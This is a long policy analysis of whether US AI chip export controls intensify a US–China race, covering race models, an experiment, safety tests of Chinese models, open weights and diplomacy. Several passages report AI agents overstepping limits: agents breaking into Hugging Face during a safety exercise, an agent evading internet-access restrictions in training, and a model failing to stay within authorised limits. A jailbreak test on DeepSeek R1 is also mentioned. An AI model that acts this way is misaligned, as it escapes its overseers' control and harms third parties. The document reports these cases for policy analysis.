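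In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard becomes harder to persuade as the gap grows, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model a hopeless laggard gives up. The difference again comes from who can cause a disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, so a laggard that is nearly certain to lose takes almost no risk by racing and does little harm. At a gap of 0.5, with the leader pausing, the laggard has about a 3% chance of winning and causes a catastrophe less than half a percent of the time.

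The model comes from a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. The arithmetic is sound, but the authors chose the 15% risk figure based on surveys of researchers. The model includes computing power only as one part of the capability gap.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace, and there is a risk of disaster only when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader has good reason to slow down to the pace at which safety knowledge advances. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In the paper's numerical example, if the leader slows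 down and its rival catches up and then keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Slowing down is worthwhile if the leader expects the rival to slow down too after catching up.

Being behind leads the follower to race in both cases, but this adds no danger until it catches up, because only work at the frontier creates risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, secrecy is a problem, because a firm that hides its latest models can build up a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, slowing down together works only if new models become public soon enough, and American companies already use theirs internally for months before release. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model, firms facing a high risk would stop if their rivals did, but when they can't observe one another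 well, each may keep going in the hope that another will stop first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models identical labs in one country, so none starts behind. In the model, three competing labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their pace to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and fitted the strength of the competition to them, so neither is a result of the model.

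In Gan's model, the labs hurry because each bears only part of the danger it creates and because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the labs would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%, even though each would still ignore much of the danger to the others. Rivalry over the prize therefore has a large effect on speed and risk in the model. But the model fixes the amount of safety work, so a lab can respond to competition only by going faster, not by doing less testing.

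### How restrictions fit into the models

Only Jensen and colleagues include a policy that acts directly on access to compute, and that policy is a price. The other models could represent a restriction on compute only through its effect on another variable.

| Model | Who can cause a disaster | What being further behind does | Where a restriction would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner | Lets the leader be safer | A wider gap, and perhaps more enmity |
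| Stafford and colleagues | Any state that deploys | Can tempt the laggard to gamble, or make it give up | Slower learning or less chance of success for the laggard |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The winner at first, then both | Usually reduces competition if both states know about it | Lower capability for one state |
| Jensen and colleagues | Every competitor, in the main version | Is safer if the leader's advantage is very large | A higher price for compute |
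| Roussel and colleagues | The winner | Makes the laggard less willing to pause | A wider gap |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Whichever firm is at the frontier | Makes the follower race to catch up | A lower top speed for one firm, though both have the same one |
| Gan | Every lab | Nothing, because the labs are identical | Nowhere, since foreign rivals are left out |

None of these models explains where enmity comes from, so anyone using one has to assume how much a restriction would add to it. The answer to the critics' main question depends on that assumption. Chinese leaders may have thought an American victory in AI almost intolerable before October 2022, in which case the restrictions could hardly have made them think worse of it. That would favour the defenders of restrictions. But the critics' case is stronger if Chinese leaders regarded AI mainly as a way to improve the economy, as much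 of their published policy suggests, because the restrictions may then have persuaded them that more was at stake.

The simplest models also treat the race as a single moment, while the effects of a restriction probably change over the years. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5 give the leader a safety level of 0.2. If a restriction widens the gap to 0.4 and raises enmity to 0.8, safety rises to 0.5, so the restriction has helped if powerful AI arrives at this point. But if powerful AI arrives later, when the laggard's own chip industry has brought the gap back to 0.1 and enmity is still 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.125, lower than the 0.2 it would have been without the restriction.

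## Do developers who are catching up take less care in practice?

Chinese developers seem to take less care than the leading American ones, but nobody has shown that this is because they are behind or short of chips. The closest laboratory test of the theory that developers who are behind take more risks also supports it only weakly.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. They played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds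 and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

The winner could still suffer a "setback" and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. A small amount of risk could be very profitable. In a nine-round race in that group, a single Unsafe move against a rival who always played Safe would win the whole prize with a setback risk of about 7%.

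Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how that person played. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their taste for risk did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved, and those players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

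They then searched the moves of 338 players for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to take a risk if their rival had just taken one. In the fullest version of the analysis, for a player who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised a 50% chance of playing Unsafe next to about 65%.

Being behind had a smaller and less certain effect. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048, against the usual limit of 0.05) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Neither this effect nor that of the rival's last move was significant in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimate pointed the other way, with those ahead slightly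 more likely to play it again. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

### Why the game is a poor guide to states

Players in the experiment fell behind by playing Safe more often than their rivals, so those in the lead tended to be people who already liked playing Unsafe. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from that of their habits.

The rules also encouraged players who were behind to play Unsafe. Only a winner, or a player who tied for first place, could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could play Unsafe without that risk and earn the extra 1.4 points each round. A real developer in second place can still cause an accident, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, and so has more reason to be careful than a losing player in the game.

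A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI disaster would hurt the rival and everyone else. It isn't clear how sharing the danger would change people's choices, since some might take more care for the sake of others and some might take less because they would bear only part of the harm. The stakes were tiny too. Each volunteer got £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of at most £5, so the results are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought its security was at risk.

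Older experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han give the general idea some support. People in contests took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward, although the results varied with the rules. But the new experiment had no equivalent of a compute restriction. A closer test would slow down one randomly chosen player in each game, then tell some of the slowed players that their rival had caused it and others that it was bad luck. If the first group played Unsafe more often, that would suggest that players take risks out of resentment as well as because they are behind.

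*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Fernández Domingos and Han, tested language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). That order reversed when the prompt described the head of its company as a risk-taker, and position made little difference to another OpenAI model's choices.

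The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to mean much. Pham and colleagues checked one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time. The results are better evidence of how models respond to prompts than of how companies or states behave in a race.

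### What testers have found in Chinese models

Much of the best-known evidence against Chinese developers comes from their American competitors and the US government. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also cites the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to CBRN weapons far less often than leading American models did.

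Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the controls. These are good reasons to look for other evidence, though they don't make the findings wrong.

CAISI's results for Chinese models have been mixed. It found that GLM-5.2, a 2026 model from Z.ai, would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But CAISI also thought the model might resist jailbreaks and hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open models it had tested. This favourable finding is more credible because it comes from an American agency, and it suggests that Chinese safeguards can improve while chips are scarce.

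The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, also tests Chinese models, and in July 2025 it published results for 15 models from three companies. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT's tests have identified high risks, but most of the published results don't name the models. The tests therefore support the view that many Chinese models have weak safeguards, but outsiders usually can't tell which developers are responsible.

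Chinese companies have also been slow to keep their promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it calls compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments within China.

Companies' publications are an unreliable guide to how much safety work they do. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, Alibaba has described its methods for making models behave as intended and for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Other companies may do similar work without publishing it. A department's name can also suggest more safety work than the department does. ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, but the work listed in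 TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly collecting, generating and cleaning data.

### Open weights and missing safeguards

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards. Even if GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks fairly well, that gives little protection against a skilled user with a copy. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release the weights of strong models.

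The danger grows as the models improve. A joint American and British evaluation, reported by Lawfare, found Kimi K3 roughly equivalent to the best American models of about six months earlier. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that an American company restricts with safeguards could be available to anyone within about six months.

Chip shortages could plausibly make AI less safe by encouraging developers to release model weights openly, even if no company skipped any tests. Scientific American reports that when Moonshot ran out of capacity for new subscribers in July 2026, it still planned to release Kimi K3's weights, which would let others run the model themselves. But Chinese developers would have commercial reasons for open releases even without chip restrictions.

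What officials tolerate also matters. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The releases have put Chinese technology into use around the world and may have won China some goodwill.

Beijing may be becoming less tolerant of open releases. In July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The government may introduce different levels of control for different models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. By late October China had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said they would not end open releases.

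### What China's rules cover

Since August 2023, China has had binding rules on chatbots and other generative AI offered to the public. They require developers to control what their models say, and the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has set out tests that models must pass. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that a substantial part of those tests concerns the Communist Party's idea of safety. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that political requirements have become more common in Chinese technical standards for AI. A Chinese developer can therefore spend a lot on meeting official safety requirements while doing little to stop its model from helping someone make a weapon.

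Other binding rules address more familiar harms. New regulations ban AI services that imitate people from offering children virtual partners or family members. Before finalising them, the government dropped some requirements that companies would have found hard to meet, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An article on AI added to the Cybersecurity Law provides for better monitoring of risks but creates no new duties for developers, AI Safety in China notes.

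Most of China's work on catastrophic risks is voluntary or advisory, but there is a good deal of it:

- In February 2025 Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).
- In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing the risks of frontier models, along with results from their own tests.
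- In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety tests to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. China's main standards body for AI has also set up a working group on safety.
- Thirteen Chinese companies have signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.
- In September 2026 the standards body issued the third version of its AI safety framework, and the internet regulator drew attention to biological risks and to the danger of people losing control of AI.

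China also produces research on the safety of frontier models. Concordia AI collected papers with substantial Chinese involvement from April 2023 to May 2024 and found work in several areas, though relatively little on understanding how large models work inside. This evidence shows that Chinese institutions have become more interested in safety while the controls have been in force, but it doesn't prove that companies test their models well before release.

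### Would more chips make Chinese developers more careful?

Scarce compute is a poor explanation for missing basic safety tests, because such tests need very little of it. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten trillion tokens (fragments of text), then asks it 10,000 dangerous questions and gets answers of 1,000 tokens each. The answers total ten million tokens, a millionth of the number used in training, and each token takes less computation than it would in training. Longer tests of agents and extra training to make a model refuse take more compute, but any company able to train a frontier model has enough compute to check whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

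A shortage of compute could still affect safety indirectly. A company that has lost months because its chips were busy may want to make up the time before release. Testing also takes skilled staff who could otherwise be improving the model. Several other causes could produce the same weak safeguards, but each should leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Scarce compute | Companies that lose the most compute cut their testing the most |
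| Commercial pressure | Companies test less when a rival is about to release a model, even if they have plenty of chips |
| Different priorities | Even well-supplied companies test thoroughly for political content but not for help with weapons |
| A young field | Safeguards improve as companies gain experience, in China and elsewhere |

Different priorities and a young field could explain the evidence so far at least as well as scarce compute. Chinese regulators demand a great deal on political content and much less on weapons, so companies have a strong reason to concentrate on political content. Many Chinese developers also started building large language models only after the release of ChatGPT. Commercial pressure probably matters too, because Chinese developers compete hard with one another and earn far less than the leading American ones.

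The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power could provide a useful comparison, because it should hurt larger companies with their own data centres in China less than start-ups that rent their chips. Researchers could give models from both groups the same dangerous requests before and after the rule took effect. If the start-ups' models became worse at refusing while the larger companies' models did not, the shortage of computing power would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to know how long each company tested its models before release, which most companies don't publish.

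Developers outside China that are behind but free to buy chips are another good comparison. Meta and xAI don't have the leading American models, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists both among the companies that have published and updated fuller safety frameworks, which set out what a company will test for and how it will respond. They did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Being behind evidently doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework, and Chinese companies might do the same if their government required it.

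The Chinese government may be more sensitive to being behind than developers are. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as the country's view of its own technology and economy has changed. If a sense of weakness leads officials to favour growth, restrictions that make them feel further behind could delay stricter rules. Restrictions seem more likely to reduce safety in this way than by leaving developers short of chips for testing. However, since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Beijing has promoted AI more strongly while also discussing catastrophic risks in more detail, which doesn't fit a simple swing between control and growth.

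### Has practice changed since the controls began?

It is hard to say how the controls changed Chinese developers' practices because there was so little to observe beforehand. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the first broad restrictions and the release of ChatGPT a month later as two shocks that hit Chinese developers almost together. Comparing the developers' behaviour before and after October 2022 would therefore mix the effect of losing access to chips with the effect of a worldwide rush to build chatbots.

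Later trends are mixed. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are compatible because a more capable model can be more dangerous even if it refuses more harmful requests. They describe frontier models in general, so they don't show that restricted developers did worse than others.

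Some of the companies most obviously short of compute have still taken precautions. By late October Moonshot had put limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Z.ai, which has since had to postpone releases, released GLM-5.3 in stages around September. Both may have acted because the government was watching them more closely or because their models had become more dangerous. But if scarce compute strongly discouraged care, the effect should have been among the easiest to see at these two companies.

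## Does a larger lead make the leading state more careful?

A longer lead over China would let the United States develop AI more carefully, but there is little sign that it would do so. American officials already say their country is ahead, yet they still cite China as a reason not to regulate. American developers compete mostly with one another, so a longer lead over China would do little to reduce the pressure on them. When they held back in 2026, they were mainly reacting to accidents with their own models.

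### The case for a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for example by putting extra work into alignment while AI systems were rapidly improving one another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and disagree with it.

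Anthropic published the fullest version of the case in May 2026. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it asks for, so each step of its argument needs checking:

1. **Length.** Tighter chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.
2. **Relief.** In a neck-and-neck race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. A long lead eases both pressures.
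3. **Use.** Companies and governments spend the extra time on safety.
4. **Terms.** Talks with China about safety go best when America is far ahead.

Anthropic mostly assumes that the leading state would use its lead to be more careful. It says that democracies would have "breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI. Yet in its hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which would be odd if developers were slowing down to work on safety. Anthropic makes recommendations on chips, distillation and exports, but doesn't ask American companies to test more or release less.

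### How long could the lead get?

A lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge spreads to rivals. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They expect spying to shorten leads further, because AI companies keep their models in networked data centres that are easier to break into than classified government sites.

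Chips also leak, though more slowly. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

Even without leaks, a 24-month lead might take more chips than the United States is expected to have. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened the restrictions. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months, which would make that a lead of about 11 months. A 24-month lead would need roughly 170 times as much compute as China has. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post in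 favour of both chip controls and safety rules, gives a higher estimate of one to two years for a tenfold advantage. A lead of about a year therefore looks achievable if the restrictions hold, but a two-year lead looks difficult.

### What does caution cost?

How long a lead the United States needs depends on what it would do with it. Astral Codex Ten argues that the safety laws under discussion in America are cheap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The blog estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million for a company that may spend $25 billion or more training its next flagship model. AI company employees told the author that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total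 nearer to 1% of training costs. A later round of laws might add another 1%.

A developer with ten times its rival's compute still has 9.8 times as much after giving up 2%. If the tenfold advantage is equivalent to a lead of one to two years, the developer loses three to six days of it. Stopping work altogether uses up far more of the lead, as the table shows for leads of seven months (about the present average) and 18 months (the middle of Anthropic's range).

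| What the leader does | Time it gives up | Left of a 7-month lead | Left of an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 2% of its compute on safety rules | 3–6 days | Nearly all of it | Nearly all of it |
| Pauses training for two weeks | Half a month | 6.5 months | 17.5 months |
| Stops for six months | 6 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| Stops for a year | 12 months | None, and it is 5 months behind | 6 months |

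So the United States doesn't need a longer lead to test its models properly. A long lead would matter if developers had to pause development for a long time, perhaps because they found that a powerful model was deceiving them and they didn't know how to fix it.

The table probably overstates how much of its lead the United States would lose by stopping, because it assumes that China would carry on at the same speed. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. This makes the American lead hard to extend, but it also means that they would have less to learn from if American progress stopped.

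### Would Washington spend the lead on safety?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: being overtaken, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. A long lead makes it less likely that China will overtake the United States, but it helps to prevent a loss of control only if somebody uses the time for safety. They doubt that the current administration would. They say it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

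Some defenders of chip restrictions don't want to use the lead to introduce safety rules. Feith told senators in June 2026 that export controls were entirely consistent with light-touch regulation at home, and that America should "innovate aggressively". He values the lead because it brings military and economic power and keeps that power from Beijing.

American officials have often used China as an argument against regulation. Arbel and Tokson recall that one of Trump's first acts as president was to cancel Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI developers. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause to work on safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*,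 recounts that supporters made the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which never became law.

This record shows that rivalry with China is a popular argument against regulation, but not that it is the real reason for opposing it. Arbel and Tokson say that a race can put real pressure on developers or simply give them an alibi. A longer lead would relieve real pressure but wouldn't stop anyone from using the alibi.

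The timing of events suggests that the size of the lead has not mattered much to American policy. Trump cancelled Biden's October 2023 order on his first day in office, a week before DeepSeek's success shook the stock market. The change of president explains the cancellation much better than the size of the gap does. The cancellation could look like evidence for Anthropic's view only because Chinese models were probably further behind when Biden issued the order. Confidence about the lead has not made Trump keener on rules either. In September 2026 he insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so, and at about the same time he played down calls for a slowdown, as Rendall and colleagues note. In November he said people had to be careful with AI but opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control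 of military SI*.

Other officials might not believe in the lead even if it were long, as happened during the missile gap scare. Public tests cover only the models that Chinese developers choose to show, and a government that suspects China has a secret project won't readily give up six months of its lead.

Abiri describes how this could go wrong for both countries. Each drops its safeguards because it fears that the other will get ahead, and both end up more exposed to the same dangers, a result Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation. The policy makes sense only if three things are true:

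- A country that moves faster gets a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow innovation a lot.
- Speed without safeguards makes a country more secure.

Abiri rejects all three. On the durability of leads, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months, though such percentages are a poor guide to the length of a lead. On innovation, Abiri mainly draws a comparison with environmental standards, crediting them with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. The analogy is loose, and Astral Codex Ten's estimate of compliance costs is more direct evidence that modest rules would do little harm. Abiri's argument about security is harder to rebut. Weakly guarded models can help terrorists make biological weapons and hostile states spread propaganda, and building such models first does not protect a country from these uses.

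Abiri's argument counts against Feith's combination of chip controls abroad and few rules at home. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic's position, since Anthropic says it wants a lead so that developers can take more care.

### Rivals at home

A longer lead over China would not ease the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Arbel and Tokson say that the leading developers change places on public leaderboards every month, so an American company that delays a model has far more to fear from American competitors in the next few weeks than from a Chinese company seven months behind.

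Anthropic has said that competition limits how careful it will be. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is some of the best evidence that rivalry reduces care, since a company known for its caution changed a written commitment. It also gives the defenders' argument some support, because a company that makes pausing depend on a lead might pause if it had one. But Anthropic's nearest competitors are American, so it could be two years ahead of Alibaba and still have no lead over OpenAI.

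Developers still held back later that year despite their rivalry. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training, and the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

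OpenAI did all this without a 12-month lead over China and with American rivals close behind or level, so some care is evidently possible in a tight race. However, OpenAI had commercial reasons to pause. Its agents had already attacked another business, which brought bad publicity and legal risk, and customers are unlikely to want an agent that ignores its limits. These reasons would be much weaker for a danger that fell mostly on other people or had not yet caused an accident.

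Company leaders also began to call for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Neither promised to slow down alone, as one would expect if each was worried mainly about the other. Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. According to VOA, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than themselves.

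Defenders of a long lead argue that the US government could address domestic rivalry by making all American developers slow down together. None would then lose ground to the others, and a long lead over China would make the slowdown less risky. The argument is sound, but it makes the safety benefits depend almost entirely on the government, for which the evidence of willingness is weakest. The slowdown might also take longer than the lead allows. In Gan's model of competing labs, the pace that would maximise their joint profits takes 51 months longer than the race does, more than double the longest lead Anthropic hopes for. The scenario is pessimistic, but it suggests that even two years might not be enough if the danger were severe.

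### Does strength bring China to terms?

Anthropic thinks that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. It gives no example, and the early nuclear age is a discouraging one. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and the two countries did not sign the treaty on missile defences until 1972, long after the United States had lost its monopoly. Much else had changed by then, but rough equality seems to have been at least as good a basis for agreement as a monopoly.

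A longer lead might make cooperation easier. McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output support the case for chip controls, said at a panel discussion reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this complicated talks on cooperation. If China lost that hope, it might accept rules that bound both sides, but it might equally see them as a way to keep it behind permanently.

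Even if a long lead makes the leading state more careful, it could make its rivals more reckless. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think such a war is less likely over AI, partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and partly because many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, but they worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. They also suggest that weaker nuclear powers might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch their weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

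The nearest thing to a test is the dialogue that the United States and China agreed in September 2026. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and promised another exchange by November. The Chinese government used the usual name and said the exchange would take place in November.

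In a speech reported on 11 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That would improve safety by addressing how developers behave before anything goes wrong.

The warning channel has a more limited purpose and still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. One likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts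 down a hospital. McGuire said the current relationship might not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit.

Beijing agreed to this dialogue while Nvidia's best chips were still banned, so the chip controls did not prevent it. Showing that the controls helped is much harder. The United States was ahead by only months, well short of the long lead that Anthropic wants, and it had loosened its limits on some chips in January. The summer's accidents also gave both governments a separate reason to talk, because an agent that escapes from an American company could do damage in China.

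The American rule of 16 November on rented computing power put more strain on the arrangement. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against the understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion.

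When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he still called on the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

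VOA reports that neither government included the agreement on military decisions in a written statement after the talks. Without a text, it is hard to say what either side has promised. The agreement covers more than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chip controls were in force then too.

The dispute over chips has so far strained relations between the two governments but has not ended their contacts. Beijing may be keeping the two subjects apart because it wants both the talks and the chips. But the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, and a trade truce is due to expire in January 2027, which would be an obvious time for either side to use one as leverage over the other. On 23 November the Chinese foreign ministry repeated its opposition to the controls, according to Global Times' *China reiterates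 stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Neither government appears to have said publicly whether the round of AI talks planned for November took place.

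## Can restrictions be designed so that they add less pressure to race?

Governments can design restrictions that give a rival less reason to build its own chips or to hurry, but the designs that add the least pressure depend on trust that the United States and China mostly lack. A restriction pushes a rival to build its own chips if it expects to lose access to foreign ones permanently or without warning. It pushes the rival to hurry if the rival thinks it will lose the race by waiting. Governments need to check for each pressure separately, because a design can ease one and worsen the other.

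| Design | The rival's reason to build its own supply | The rival's reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips a generation or more behind the best | Weaker, if buyers expect the sales to last | Weaker, though the rival also has more compute to race with |
| Control chipmaking tools more tightly than chips | Weaker for chips, stronger for tools | Weaker while chips stay on sale |
| License rented compute | Weaker while the licences seem safe | Stronger if a cut-off looks likely |
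| Give access in return for safety conditions | Weaker for states that qualify | Weaker, because carelessness could cost them their chips |
| Limit both sides | Much the same, unless the deal includes chips | Weaker, if each side believes the other |

### Selling older chips and keeping back the tools

Selling a rival chips that are good but not the best takes orders away from its domestic chipmakers, but how well this works depends on how the seller sets the limit. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years, and the seller allows chips half as good as today's best. If the limit stays fixed, buyers get a quarter of the best performance after two years and an eighth after four, and domestic chipmakers only have to match the same imports each year. If the seller always allows chips that are two years old, buyers always get half the best performance, and domestic chipmakers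 have to compete with imports that keep improving. The American limit of January 2026 is fixed. Trump's suggestion in an interview that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years is closer to a moving limit, but buyers can't plan data centres around an informal remark.

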